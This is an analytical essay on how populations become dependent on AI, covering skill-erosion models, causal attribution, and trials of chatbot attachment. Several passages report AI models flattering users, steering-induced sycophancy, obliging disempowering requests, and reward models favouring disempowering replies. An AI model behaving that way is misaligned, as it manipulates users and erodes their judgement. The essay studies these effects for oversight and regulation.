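The thresholds for adopting and abandoning AI therefore differ. In a population of experts, a lone AI user earns b while everyone else earns 1, so AI spreads only if b exceeds 1. In a population that relies on AI, a lone person who stops using it has little skill at first and attracts few imitators. Their skill and influence grow over time, but they may go back to AI before either has grown much. Independent work spreads only if each person who stops using AI converts, on average, more than one AI user before going back. Lambiotte proves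 that this happens exactly when the person's average skill over their time without AI exceeds b. At the default rates, b must fall below about 0.32 for independent work to spread.

When b is between 0.32 and 1, a population stays as it is, whether expert or dependent. Without skill erosion, both thresholds would be 1, and a population that had adopted AI would return to independent work as soon as b fell below 1. The speed of relearning sets the lower threshold. Doubling that speed raises the threshold to 0.49, so b doesn't have to fall as far before people return to independent work. The speed of erosion doesn't affect either threshold, but faster erosion means a population tips into dependence when fewer people use AI. With b at 0.6, raising the erosion rate from half its default value to twice that value lowers the tipping point from 71 per cent of people using AI to 48 per cent.

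In this model, the system only has to work competently for dependence to grow, because people lose skill whenever it does their work for them. The developer influences b and how much practice the product leaves to its users, and the adopters do the copying. A model without skill erosion would predict that people go back to working as they did before when a period of low prices ends.

### A temporary price cut

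Suppose that b is 0.6 and nearly everyone is a skilled independent worker. The vendor then cuts its price, which raises b to 1.1. AI now has a higher payoff than expertise, and the number of users initially grows by about 8 per cent per unit of time. As former users return to independent work with weakened skills, the average payoff of working without AI falls, and adoption speeds up. Once nearly everyone uses AI and has lost most of their skill, the vendor restores the old price. b returns to 0.6, a level at which experts would never have adopted AI, but this is still well above 0.32, so the population stays dependent.

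In the earlier terms for the cost of a suspension, On is now 0.6 per person, Never is 1, and Off is about 0 immediately after a suspension begins. The dependence cost is therefore 0.6, made up of a benefit of −0.4 and an impairment of 1. People earn less than if they had never used the system, but they would earn even less if they gave it up.

Their loss would be temporary. During a suspension their skill recovers as 1 − e^(−0.2t), which passes 0.6 after 4.6 units of time, and they make up the whole loss after about 11 units. Lambiotte suggests a week as an illustrative unit. On that scale, a withdrawal as short as Italy's four-week ChatGPT ban would show only the loss, while a three-month suspension would leave people better off than staying with AI. The same workforce could therefore meet a specification that limits the loss from a year's suspension but fail one that limits the loss from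 a month's.

Lambiotte's own simulation of a temporary advantage differs slightly in that people ignore their peers and choose at random in 2 per cent of their decisions, so there is always someone to copy. This brings the thresholds closer together, to 0.48 and 0.82. The benefit rises from 0.6 to 1.2 for a fixed time and then returns to 0.6. When the rise lasted 15 time units, none of the 20 simulated populations stayed dependent. At 16 units 30 per cent did, and at 17 all of them did. A rise to 1.1 would presumably have to last longer, since AI would spread more slowly.

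### Whom each baseline charges

If the system served its users competently throughout the price cut and never promoted itself, the remaining loss from dependence, 0.6 per person, could be attributed to any of the parties or to none.

| Comparison | Dependence in the comparison world | Charge |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Almost none | 0.6 to the system |
| Inaction, with the system never deployed | None | 0.6 to the system |
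| Inaction, with neutral service at the actual prices | The same as now | 0 to the system |
| Stepwise inaction, with neutral service, after the price returns | The same as now | 0 to the system |
| Developer keeps the original price | Almost none | 0.6 to the developer |
| People don't copy AI users | Almost none | 0.6 to the adopters |

When the system serves users neutrally, it is correct to attribute none of their dependence to the system's own conduct. But a rule that covered only that conduct would let a vendor use a discount to make a whole workforce dependent, and the vendor could then point out that its current price is ordinary. The stepwise baseline supports that defence, because by the time anyone looks, the discount is over and the lost skills are part of the starting point.

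Attributing the dependence to the developer is also problematic because, under the but-for test, the developer and the adopters are each responsible for the full 0.6. The discount led to lasting dependence only because people copied one another and their skills faded.

### What the related models agree on

*Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues, 2026) presented a similar model a month before Lambiotte published his, which he developed independently. Both find that skill loss can hold a population in either of two stable states, and that crowding, the loss of value when AI-assisted work becomes too alike to stand out, works against this. Their agreement is good evidence that the mathematics is right, but the two models share most of their assumptions about people.

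Both models also show that a population's average skill is not enough to predict whether dependence will last. When Frigerio and colleagues gave everyone the average skill, either state could persist for benefits between about 0.33 and 0.92. When they tracked individuals whose skills adapted about as fast as their habits, the range narrowed to between 0.79 and 0.96, because people who still worked independently stayed more skilled than the average. With those settings, a benefit that rose to 1.1 and returned to 0.6 would leave no lasting dependence, although the averaged model predicts lasting dependence. Lambiotte started populations with the same share of AI users and the same average skill, and some became fully dependent while others gave up AI altogether, depending on how skill was divided between users and non-users. In his main example, skill held by a non-user counted about three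 times as much towards a return to independent work as skill held by an AI user.

The models differ on what a better-designed product could achieve. Lambiotte concludes that tools which keep users engaged would slow the erosion of skill without changing either threshold. Frigerio and colleagues let skill fall only to a minimum level η, and in their simplest case two stable states are possible only if

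(1 − η)/(1 + ρ) > c + 8m.

Here ρ compares how fast skills adapt with how often people change their habits, c is the strength of crowding, and m is the rate of random switching. With ρ at 1 and the usual values of 0.25 for c and 0.002 for m, lock-in disappears once users always keep about 47 per cent of full skill. The disagreement comes from the assumptions, because a tool that only delays the loss of skill eventually leaves long-term users with no skill, whereas a tool that permanently preserves some skill can prevent lock-in. A trial of a few months might not reveal the difference between these tools.

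Making AI output more varied reduces crowding, but it can also keep people using AI at lower levels of benefit. In an example from Frigerio and colleagues, it lowered the benefit at which people gave up AI from 0.79 to 0.65, but barely changed the benefit at which they took it up, from 0.96 to 0.95. This is a problem for any rule based on adoption, because a developer could make such an improvement for good reasons and an auditor who watched only new adoption would see almost no effect.

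Park, Kim and Han (2026) reach a bleaker conclusion in *The enrichment paradox*. In their simulations, human capability collapses once AI reaches about 85 per cent of expert performance, and a population that has lost its skill hardly ever recovers. The lack of recovery follows from their assumption that learning requires existing skill, so a person with none relearns about 25 times more slowly than a person with half of full skill. In Lambiotte's model, by contrast, workers relearn fastest when they have the most to learn. Either assumption could be right for some kinds of work, and an experiment could show which.

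Park and colleagues acknowledge that current evidence supports their rates of skill loss but not their threshold of 0.85 or the two stable states. The 0.85 figure appears only in simulations with random variation between people. In their basic equations, the independent state remains stable until AI fully matches experts. They estimated rates of forgetting from one observation in each of four fields, including the Polish colonoscopy study, so they had no data left to check the fit. Their larger comparison, of school mathematics scores in 15 countries, tracks the spread of the internet, not AI.

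Other models vary the cause of lock-in or how much foresight people have. *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk* (2026) proves that, in one class of financial-market models, hysteresis can't occur unless skills degrade. This matches Lambiotte's result that the two thresholds coincide when skills don't erode. The proof doesn't extend to every market, and in Arthur's model, customers lock themselves in without losing any skill.

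Yang and colleagues model a worker who plans ahead. On a task that offers training, a low-skilled worker would earn 15 by delegating to AI and only 10 by working alone. The best plan is still to work alone, because skilled workers can later earn 100 on novel problems that AI can't solve. Workers in Lambiotte's model don't plan ahead, so part of its lock-in comes from short-sightedness, and professionals who think about their careers might resist it better. However, Yang and colleagues' rewards are illustrative, and AI systems now solve many problems that nobody had solved before, which weakens the reason to keep practising.

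*Cognitive Debt* (2026) differs from Lambiotte's main model on who becomes dependent. In *Cognitive Debt*, AI is most useful to skilled people, so they use it most, lose their skill faster and can end up less skilled than people who started behind them. In Lambiotte's main model, the least skilled adopt first. When he let AI users benefit from their own skill, the range of benefit levels that allow two stable states narrowed from 0.24 to 0.05, so lock-in was still possible but much less likely.

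None of this work measures a threshold in a real population. Lambiotte states that his model is not calibrated against data, and Hila's is a schematic argument. The models support the claim that giving up AI can be much harder than taking it up, but not any particular number for a safety specification.

### Why hysteresis defeats proportional attribution

Dividing dependence in proportion to each party's contribution works reasonably well for the clinics in the running example. A push of 0.5 adds 0.5 to that year's cost whether the clinics start at 2 or at 5, doubling the push doubles the increase, and the effect fades by a tenth a year. None of these three properties holds under hysteresis, the persistence of a change after its cause has gone.

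In Lambiotte's model, the upper threshold is 1 when there is very little exploration. If the vendor's discount raises the benefit from 0.6 to 0.98 and the system's flattery makes AI-assisted work seem worth another 0.03, the total is 1.01, and the whole population becomes dependent if both last long enough. The system supplied only 7 per cent of the increase in the benefit, but under the but-for test it is responsible for all of the dependence, because nobody would have become dependent without its flattery. The same is true of the discount, and Shapley shares would split the result equally between the two.

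The share of dependence attributed to the system also depends on the size of the discount. If the discount had raised the benefit to 0.9, the same push from the system would have brought it to 0.93 and changed almost nothing. If the discount had raised the benefit to 1.1, the population would have tipped anyway, and the push would again have made almost no difference. The system behaves identically in all three cases, but the inaction baseline attributes almost none of the increased dependence to it in these two cases and all of it in the original one.

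The length of the discount raises the same problem. In Lambiotte's simulations, ending the price cut at any point in the first 15 time units would have left no lasting dependence. An analyst using the stepwise baseline with a rollout would ask at each step how much lasting dependence one more unit of low prices would add. This method would attribute none of the dependence to the first 15 units, 30 per cent to the sixteenth, 70 per cent to the seventeenth and none to any later ones. Dividing it equally among the 17 units would be simpler, but would misstate how much each one added.

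A verifier could avoid some of these difficulties by estimating probabilities before deployment. In the Alpha and Beta example, suppose the two are level and the system persuades one clinic to choose Beta instead of Alpha. Beta's chance of taking the whole market rises from about 48 to 52 per cent, a modest and well-defined effect that would be the same size at any other point before lock-in. Arthur writes that afterwards "exact causality would be hard to assign". Once Beta has won, the persuaded clinic either tipped the market or made no difference, and finding out which would require replaying every later choice.

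Even estimating the probabilities requires knowing where the threshold is. With the benefit at 0.98, the push is decisive if people almost never experiment. If they choose at random in 2 per cent of decisions, the threshold falls to 0.82, and the discount alone would have been enough. Nobody knows to within 2 percentage points how often clinic managers experiment. A verifier that allowed for both possibilities would have to report that the system caused anywhere from none to all of the dependence.

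Stopping the push afterwards wouldn't help either, because the benefit would drop only from 1.01 to 0.98, and the population would not return to independent work until the benefit fell below 0.32. Under the inaction baseline, a system whose push had been decisive would receive the full charge every year, however well it behaved later.

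## What trials and field data can separate

Few of the numbers in these adoption models come from real workplaces. A researcher looking for better ones might start with a vendor's usage records, which would probably show that the clinics that use an AI scheduler most this year also use it most next year. Using the system may have changed those clinics, for example because receptionists forgot how to write a rota. Or the clinics may have differed all along, perhaps because they were always short of staff. Only changes the system caused count towards the attributed dependence, and the usage records could look the same either way.

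### Past use and lasting differences

Heckman's *Heterogeneity and State Dependence* (1981) studies the same puzzle in women's employment. Women who have worked in the past are more likely to work in the future. In what Heckman calls true state dependence, working changes a woman's later choices, so an otherwise identical woman who had not worked would behave differently. In spurious state dependence, past work predicts future work only because women differ in lasting ways that the researcher hasn't measured (unobserved heterogeneity).

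Heckman illustrates the difference between spurious and true state dependence with urns of red and black balls. Each person draws a ball in every period, puts it back, and works if the ball is red. Spurious state dependence arises when people's urns hold different mixtures that never change. True state dependence arises when everyone starts with the same mixture, but drawing a red ball adds more red balls to that person's urn.

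Receptionists who choose each week between the AI scheduler and a handwritten rota could fit either description. With fixed differences, half are keen and use the scheduler in 80 per cent of weeks, and half are reluctant and use it in 20 per cent. With true state dependence, the receptionists are identical, and each has a 68 per cent chance of using the scheduler after a week with it and a 32 per cent chance after a week without it.

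| Chance of using the scheduler this week | Fixed differences | True state dependence |
|---|---|---|
| After using it last week | 68% | 68% |
| After not using it last week | 32% | 32% |
| After using it in both of the last two weeks | 76% | 68% |
| After a week in which nobody could use it | 50% | 32% |

Two weeks of records can't separate the explanations. A third week helps, because with fixed differences a receptionist who has used the scheduler two weeks in a row is probably one of the keen ones. Suspending the scheduler for a week separates them more clearly. With fixed differences, use returns to its old level at once, but with true state dependence it restarts at a lower level (assuming an enforced week off affects people in the same way as a chosen one).

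Economists therefore prefer panel data, which follow the same people over time, and allow each person a different typical level of use. A researcher who assumes the same level for everyone mistakes people's lasting keenness for an effect of their past use. Heckman found that past work affected later work among women past their childbearing years, but that methods that handled the differences between women poorly greatly overstated the effect.

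Panel data don't show whether earlier use affects later use if the unmeasured differences change over time. In another of Heckman's urns, someone replaces some of the balls at random after each draw, whatever colour was drawn. Similarly, a clinic with a staff shortage that lasts several months uses the scheduler heavily during the shortage and less afterwards, without its earlier use affecting its later use. The differences between women in Heckman's data also faded with time, so a model that treated them as permanent would have misjudged the effect of past work.

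PsyPost's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* described a panel survey of chatbot users. People who felt more isolated tended to use chatbots more for company four months later, and further isolation tended to follow the increased use. This suggests that lonely people seek out chatbots and that chatbots may also make them lonelier. The researchers accounted for events such as break-ups and house moves, but a slow change they did not ask about, such as a worsening illness, could still produce both patterns.

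### The reflection problem

Comparisons become harder still when people influence one another. Clinics in the same region may use AI to a similar extent because they copy each other, which the economist Charles Manski calls an endogenous effect. They may also do so because they face the same staff shortage or have similar patients, a correlated effect. Manski (2006), in *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences and Life*, compares the problem to watching a person and their mirror image move together. Without some knowledge of optics and human behaviour, no number of observations would show which one made the other move.

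Manski (1991), in *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects*, proves that this reflection problem can remain even if groups have no hidden differences. In a simple version of the model,

y = βm + γz + u,

where y is the number of tasks that a clinic hands to the scheduler, m is the average number in its region, z is the clinic's number of unfilled posts, and u is everything else, which averages out to zero. The coefficient β measures how strongly clinics copy their neighbours.

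If β is 0.5 and γ is 1, averaging the equation over a region gives m = 0.5m + average z, so m is twice the average number of vacancies. If every clinic in a region has the same number of vacancies, each clinic hands over two tasks per vacancy on average. Clinics that ignored their neighbours and handed over two tasks per vacancy would produce the same data. The two cases would differ only if something changed, such as one clinic filling a vacancy. That clinic would take back two tasks if it ignored its neighbours, but only one if it copied them.

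The data are no more useful if vacancies are unrelated to region, because every region then has the same average number of vacancies. Manski finds that researchers can estimate β only when vacancies and region are moderately related. For example, clinics in the north might average four vacancies and clinics in the south two, with some variation within each region. A clinic with three vacancies would then hand over seven tasks in the north and five in the south if it copied its neighbours, but six in either region if it didn't.

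Even for this comparison, the researcher must know which clinics each clinic copies. Managers might pay more attention to other clinics in the same chain than to those nearby, and Manski proves that researchers can't identify the right group from records of behaviour alone. The gap of two tasks could also have another cause, such as a northern health authority that promotes AI. A verifier relying on such records could not tell whether copying accounted for half of the region's use or none of it.

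### Relationship-seeking chatbots

Randomised trials avoid much of this difficulty because chance decides who gets which version of a system, so keen and reluctant people are about equally common in every group. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) used this approach to test one kind of system behaviour, varying how strongly a chatbot tried to befriend its users.

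They used a steering vector, a list of numbers added to a language model's internal calculations to push its behaviour in a chosen direction. They trained the vector on pairs of warm and cold replies and applied it to Llama 3.1 70B, an openly available model, at five strengths (λ = −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1). At −1 the model was cold and formal, and at 0 it behaved as it normally would. At 1 it was at its warmest, with jokes, displays of emotion and claims to have lived through things.

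Researchers could also use written instructions to make a model warm or cold, but participants might override them by asking the model to change its manner. When users did this halfway through a simulated conversation, the model's relationship-seeking score changed by about 4 points on a ten-point scale if researchers had set its manner with instructions, and by less than 0.25 points if they had used steering vectors.

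In the main trial, 2,028 British adults signed up to talk to the chatbot for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. A further 1,506 had a single session and answered more questions about a month later. Participants were randomly assigned a vector strength, a topic (emotional and personal matters or British policy), and a chatbot that either did or did not remember earlier conversations. The trial therefore varied how the system behaved, what people used it for, and a product feature that a developer would normally choose.

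Participants rated their attachment on scales from 0 to 100. Relationship-seeking models raised reliance by 2.71 points and separation distress, or sadness that the week's conversations were over, by 6.04. Emotional topics raised reliance by 8.61 points. Memory made little difference to most outcomes, but the trial could not test whether it makes switching to another chatbot harder, because participants had none to switch to.

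On these figures, the topic of conversation increased reliance about three times as much as the chatbot's manner did. But the researchers assigned each participant a category of topic, and participants chose only from a menu of 25 subjects within it, so the topic was not an adoption choice in this trial. The 8.61 points measure the average effect of emotional conversations on participants, and people who seek out such conversations might react more or less strongly. Future researchers could find out by asking participants which kind of topic they prefer, assigning topics at random, and comparing the effect of emotional topics on people who wanted them with the effect on people who did not.

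The wording of the questions may also have contributed to the gap. To measure reliance, Kirk and colleagues asked whether participants wished they could discuss problems or decisions with the AI between sessions, and whether they had used its information or advice. Someone who had spent the week debating policy had less reason to agree. This might explain much of the 7.21-point gap at the end of the first week, but it explains less well why the gap grew to 10.06 points by the end of the fourth.

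The effect of the chatbot's manner depends on which settings are compared. The 2.71 points are the difference between the two warm settings and the two cold ones, not between a warm model and the default. Kirk and colleagues focused on this contrast because users can easily get an unsteered model to change its manner. A regulator who chose the default model as the null action would need a different estimate. Halving 2.71 would not provide it, because attachment peaked at moderate warmth and fell at the warmest setting instead of rising steadily with λ. The default may not be neutral either, since Kirk and colleagues estimated that the median model released in 2025 was about as warm as their model at λ = 0.28.

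The steering vector also made the model more sycophantic, meaning more likely to agree with users and flatter them. On a standard test, sycophancy rose from 36.9 per cent at λ = −1.5 to 88.6 per cent at 1.5, a wider range than participants experienced. The trial therefore can't separate the effect of friendliness from that of flattery, or show whether a rule that banned only flattery would reduce reliance a lot or hardly at all.

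Repeated use mattered too. In the first session, participants rated the warm models 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, but by the twentieth the difference had shrunk to 4 points. Separation distress rose by an average of 1.92 points a week across all the models. Four weeks with a warm model also raised people's stated likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future by 5.83 points, whereas a single session had no detectable effect a month later. This looks like true state dependence, though participants were not randomly assigned to have one session or about twenty.

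Most of the rise in separation distress came in the final week, when participants were about to lose access. The trial came closest to measuring a suspension here, but it recorded how people felt about losing access, not what they could no longer do afterwards.

### Assigned use and chosen use

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of similar length with 981 people. The trial randomly assigned them to use text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. It found no significant effects of these conditions on loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use. People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, regardless of condition.

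Only the first of these results comes from the randomisation. The second is a correlation, and Heckman's problem applies to it, because lonely people may have talked to the chatbot more. All nine groups used a chatbot, so the randomised result only compares ways of using one and doesn't rule out that chatbot use itself affects dependence.

The paper's first version, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, did report differences between the conditions, but its analysis adjusted for how long people used the chatbot each day, which varied with the condition. The revised result is more reliable, because such an adjustment can mislead. For example, if an engaging voice keeps even contented people talking for an hour, while only lonely people talk for an hour by text, then comparing people who talked for an hour will make voice appear to reduce loneliness.

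*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) randomly assigned 183 people to spend at least 10 minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika, a popular companion chatbot, or playing word games such as Wordle. Among those who answered a follow-up survey four weeks after the study ended, 40 of the 65 word-game players (62 per cent) said they had carried on, compared with 14 of the 65 chatbot users (22 per cent).

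The word games appeared more habit-forming than Replika over three weeks of use. But habit is a poor measure of the harm from dependence, since one of the 14 people who kept talking to Replika might have had nobody else to confide in. The participants also hadn't sought out a companion, and people who do may be the most likely to become dependent on one.

In a different comparison, a chatbot appeared to have a much stronger effect on its users. Chandra, Hernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent*, asked 89 people to use a commercial chatbot for at least 10 minutes a day for social and emotional purposes, and 60 others to use AI as they normally would. Over five weeks, attachment to the AI rose by about 33 percentage points among the active users. As Guingrich and Graziano point out, the same study found no significant rise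 in dependence. A quarter of the participants dropped out, and those who disliked the daily task may have been more likely to leave.

These trials can't be ranked by how much dependence they found, because each had a different comparison group. For example, using a chatbot more than usual may increase people's attachment to it, even if they would give it up sooner than a crossword.

### Who starts it in real conversations

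In trials, researchers tell people what to use, so the results reveal little about what people do when nobody directs them. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations from ordinary use of Anthropic's model Claude. It looked for signs of "disempowerment potential", meaning that a conversation could leave someone with false beliefs, with value judgements that are not their own, or acting against their values. An AI model rated the conversations so that no researcher had to read them.

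Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a serious risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in about 1 in 1,300 conversations, according to a summary by Anthropic. Severe reliance, where people said things like they couldn't get through the day without Claude, appeared in about 1 in 2,500. These are shares of conversations rather than people, so someone who talks to Claude fifty times a day is counted fifty times. The figures may also miss people who rely on Claude completely but never say so.

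Users usually started the problematic exchanges themselves. They asked Claude to tell them what to do, judge whether they were in the wrong, or write a message for them, and tended to accept the answer with little resistance. The summary concludes that people were giving up their judgement voluntarily, with Claude "obliging rather than redirecting".

The system may contribute to dependence even when users take the lead. If neutral service means encouraging people to think a decision through, a system that writes the whole message for them departs from it, even if they asked it to. Users' approval may also shape what the system does. They gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, which predicts which replies people will favour and which developers use to reward a chatbot during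 training. It sometimes scored the more disempowering reply higher. Anthropic has an interest in the finding that users take the lead, though it published these less comfortable results alongside it.

For privacy reasons, Sharma and colleagues studied each conversation separately. They therefore could not tell whether someone had always wanted to be told what to do or had learned to want it over months of using Claude.

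Anthropic also found that moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, among conversations that users had chosen to rate. The rise was steepest after May 2025, around the time Anthropic released new models. But the people giving ratings may have changed, or users may have become more comfortable discussing personal problems. Better models also make fewer basic mistakes for users to complain about, so other conversations would make up a larger share of those rated. Anthropic does not know which explanation is right, and suggests following people across several conversations and running randomised trials.

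The study's definition of disempowerment excludes much of the dependence that would make a system hard to switch off. Losing a skill counts only if people need it to see the world accurately, judge it by their own values or act on those values. Sharma and colleagues don't count someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS. The analysis also filtered out purely technical conversations, such as help with coding, so a programmer who could no longer work without Claude would hardly affect the figures.

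Outside researchers find it hard to fill these gaps. Anthropic acknowledges that they must rely on either analyses that AI companies publish, often on questions the companies chose, or public datasets that overrepresent casual use. Anthropic has run a pilot in which three outside institutions designed their own studies of Claude usage. Even full access to one company's records would not show what people did after switching to a rival's product.

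### What individual trials miss

Most of this evidence concerns personal and emotional conversations, which are a small part of AI use. They made up 2.9 per cent of Claude conversations in another study by Anthropic. Trials of workplace systems could use the same methods, but randomising individual people or clinics would leave out most of the market processes that turn adoption into dependence.

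Competition can make a trial overstate what a system adds overall. Suppose ten clinics each earn £100,000 a month, and a scheduler's only effect is to win patients from the other clinics. If a trial gives the scheduler to five of them, those five might earn £120,000 each and the others £80,000. The trial would show a gain of £40,000 per clinic. But if all ten had the scheduler, none would gain patients and each would earn £100,000 again. The trial measures the advantage of having the system when others do not, which is a good reason for a manager to buy it.

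Imitation causes an error in the other direction. In the earlier equation, suppose steering leads a clinic to hand over one extra task, and clinics also copy half of any rise in their region's average.

| Clinics steered | Extra tasks at steered clinics | Extra tasks at other clinics | Regional average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0 | 0 |
| Half | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| All | 2 | – | 2 |

If a trial steered half of the clinics in a region, the two groups would differ by one task, but steering every clinic would add two tasks. The trial would miss half of the effect because the comparison clinics would copy their neighbours and become more dependent too.

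Trials could miss lasting lock-in altogether. In Lambiotte's model of skill loss, at the settings described earlier, a population tips into dependence only when roughly half to three-quarters of people use AI. A trial that gave AI to 5 per cent of a profession would never reach that point. Participants would drift back to independent work when it ended, and the researchers might conclude that the system was harmless. Similarly, a trial in a few hundred clinics would not cause a rival vendor to close. If one did close, both groups would lose the same alternative, so the difference between them would be zero however much harm the closure did.

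Skills may also fade too slowly for the loss to be detectable in a trial. In Lambiotte's model, someone who uses AI all the time keeps a share e^(−0.2t) of their skill after t units of time. If one unit is a week, a month of use removes about 55 per cent of it. If one unit is a month, a month of use removes only about 18 per cent, although three years would remove nearly everything. Nobody has measured which rate is closer to the truth for receptionists.

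### Randomising whole markets

Researchers could capture the effects of competition and imitation by randomising groups that contain most of the people who influence one another. A firm may be large enough to capture copying among colleagues, but competition between clinics requires a group something like a region. Manski lists experiments that assign people to groups of different compositions as one of the few sources of evidence on social effects, because chance then determines what each group is like.

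A trial of steering could randomly assign regions to have none, half or all of their clinics steered, and then randomly choose which clinics to steer in the half-steered regions. In the example above, comparing steered with unsteered clinics within the half-steered regions would give the direct effect, one task. Comparing unsteered clinics in those regions with clinics in the regions without steering would give the effect of imitation, half a task. Comparing fully steered regions with unsteered ones would give the full effect, two tasks. Randomizing prices as well would help separate the vendor's decisions from the system's conduct.

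Such trials need many regions because clinics in the same region resemble one another, and each additional one provides less new information. With 40 regions of 25 clinics each and a correlation of 0.1 between clinics in the same region, the usual correction factor is 1 + 24 × 0.1, or 3.4, so the 1,000 clinics would provide only about as much information as 294 independent ones. Tipping points are even harder to study. If a temporary price cut locked in 30 per cent of regions, a trial in 20 regions could estimate that share only to within about 20 percentage points either way.

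Vendors could reduce the cost of a trial by randomizing the order in which regions receive a new product, since many products are already released in stages. But the comparison would end when the last region got the system, which might be long before skills had faded or rivals had closed. Some effects would also cross regional boundaries. A software company that sells nationally would not close just because it lost customers in one region, and the market for large AI models spans all regions.

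### Planned suspensions

Researchers could directly measure the harm of losing the system by suspending it at randomly chosen clinics while similar clinics kept it. They could also vary the length of the suspension and the notice given, which they couldn't do with Italy's ChatGPT ban or an accidental outage. This would show whether a month without the system does more or less than thirty times as much harm as a day, and how much a week's warning reduces the harm.

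The number of clinics suspended at once would need particular care. A clinic that loses its scheduler can borrow a booking clerk from a neighbour, but there may be nobody to borrow if the whole region loses the scheduler. Suspending it at one clinic at a time would then understate the harm of a general suspension. The same method would overstate the harm for the scheduler that only draws patients from neighbouring clinics, because a clinic suspended alone would lose patients, but none would if all ten were suspended. A safety specification that covers both kinds of suspension needs evidence on both.

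Clinics with the most to lose would be the most likely to refuse to take part, and with good reason if patients might miss treatment. Suppose 80 per cent agree and lose an average of £30,000 a month. An analyst who applied that figure to every clinic would be assuming that the others would lose the same amount. Manski recommends starting with what the data imply under weaker assumptions. If the clinics that refused would lose between nothing and £200,000, the average for all clinics is between £24,000 and £64,000. If they would lose at least as much as the volunteers, the range narrows to between £30,000 and £64,000. Narrowing it further requires stronger assumptions, which make the conclusion less believable, a trade-off Manski calls the "law of decreasing credibility".

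Suspending the system can't by itself show how much of the resulting harm comes from losing the system's benefit and how much comes from impairment it caused. That requires a comparison with clinics that never had the system. A regulator could ask a few randomly chosen regions to wait several years before adopting it. Those regions would forgo any good the system does, and their clinics might lose staff and patients to places that had it. A longer wait would make the comparison more useful for measuring slow skill loss, but it would also make it harder to persuade the regions to continue.

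## Limiting attributed dependence or total dependence

Trials across whole regions would take years, and regulators would have to approve or refuse AI systems in the meantime. A specification could limit only the dependence that a system caused, or it could limit total dependence, whatever its cause. A limit on caused dependence is fairer to vendors, but a limit on the total is easier to check and also covers growth in dependence that no system encouraged.

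### The two rules

Let dₜ be the dependence cost at the end of year t, and bₜ what that cost would have been under the baseline. A rule on total dependence sets a limit L:

P(dₜ ≤ L in every year up to T) ≥ 1 − δ.

A rule on attributed dependence sets a limit A on the difference:

P(dₜ − bₜ ≤ A in every year up to T) ≥ 1 − δ.

Here δ is the acceptable chance of failure, such as 1 per cent. The inequality must hold in every world model the verifier considers and for every probability distribution those models allow. Dalrymple and colleagues propose neither rule, but both rules fit the format they define for a specification.

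Dalrymple and colleagues note that specifications may include counterfactual queries and "hyperproperties", which are conditions on several histories at once. A rule limiting attributed dependence needs this because it compares a history that includes the system's conduct with one that doesn't, whereas a rule limiting total dependence concerns a single history.

The comparison depends on how the model pairs the two histories. Suppose the baseline cost is equally likely to be 4 or 5, and the actual cost is equally likely to be 4.5 or 5.5. If the same chance events raise both, the system always adds 0.5 and stays within a limit of 1. If the events that raise one lower the other, the system adds 1.5 half the time and removes 0.5 the other half, so it breaks the limit. Data on each cost separately can't show which pairing is right. A regulator could instead limit the average difference, which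 is 0.5 either way, but that would permit a system that made half the clinics much more dependent.

### Error in the difference of two estimates

Suppose a verifier can show that actual dependence after three years will lie between 5 and 6, and baseline dependence between 3.5 and 4.8. Attributed dependence then lies between 5 − 4.8 = 0.2 and 6 − 3.5 = 2.5. The verifier therefore can't show whether the system meets a limit of 1 on attributed dependence. The verifier can show that the system meets a limit of 7 on total dependence, because this requires only the upper bound of 6.

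Subtracting the baseline from the actual cost makes the relative error much larger. The actual cost is 5.5, plus or minus 9 per cent, and the baseline is 4.15, plus or minus 16 per cent. The difference is 1.35, plus or minus 85 per cent.

These ranges overstate the problem if both costs share the same source of error. In the clinic model, four-fifths of the cost carries over each year, and adoption that grows with reliance adds another tenth. The new cost is therefore 0.9 times the old one, plus a fixed 1 from other adoption and 0.5 from the system's push. Suppose the fixed part of adoption could be anything from 0.8 to 1.2. The actual cost after three years then lies between 4.98 and 6.07 and the baseline between 3.63 and 4.71, much like the ranges above. But the difference is exactly 1.355 in every one of these models, because faster adoption raises both costs equally. A verifier that checked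 each model separately would find that the system breaks a limit of 1 on the difference.

That precision comes from assuming that the push is 0.5. Records of the actual cost show only that the fixed part of adoption and the push together add 1.5 a year. The attributed cost is 0.27 if the fixed part is 1.4 and the push is 0.1, but 2.44 if the fixed part is 0.6 and the push is 0.9. The actual cost is 5.523 in both cases, so a regulator could measure it perfectly every year and still not know whether the system had met its limit. Only a trial that varied the push could determine that.

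Clinics can measure total dependence far more easily than anyone can guarantee a limit on it, because market uncertainty doesn't cancel. If the fixed part of adoption could be as much as 2 a year, total dependence could reach 8.23 by year three, and no verifier could guarantee a limit of 7 in advance, although the system's contribution would still be 1.355.

### Build-up under yearly approval

A regulator might try to keep attribution manageable by reviewing the system every year, using the clinics' current state as the baseline each time. The model then has to predict only one year ahead. In the clinic example, the system adds 0.5 each year, so it stays under a limit of 1 at every review.

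| Year | Charge at yearly review | Cost with the push | Cost without it | Accumulated contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 3.30 | 2.80 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 4.47 | 3.52 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 10.47 | 7.21 | 3.26 |
| 20 | 0.50 | 13.42 | 9.03 | 4.39 |
| Long run | 0.50 | 15.00 | 10.00 | 5.00 |

The cost settles at 15 because 0.9 × 15 + 1.5 = 15. Without the push it would have settled at 10. The system's accumulated contribution exceeds 1 in the third year, and no yearly review detects this.

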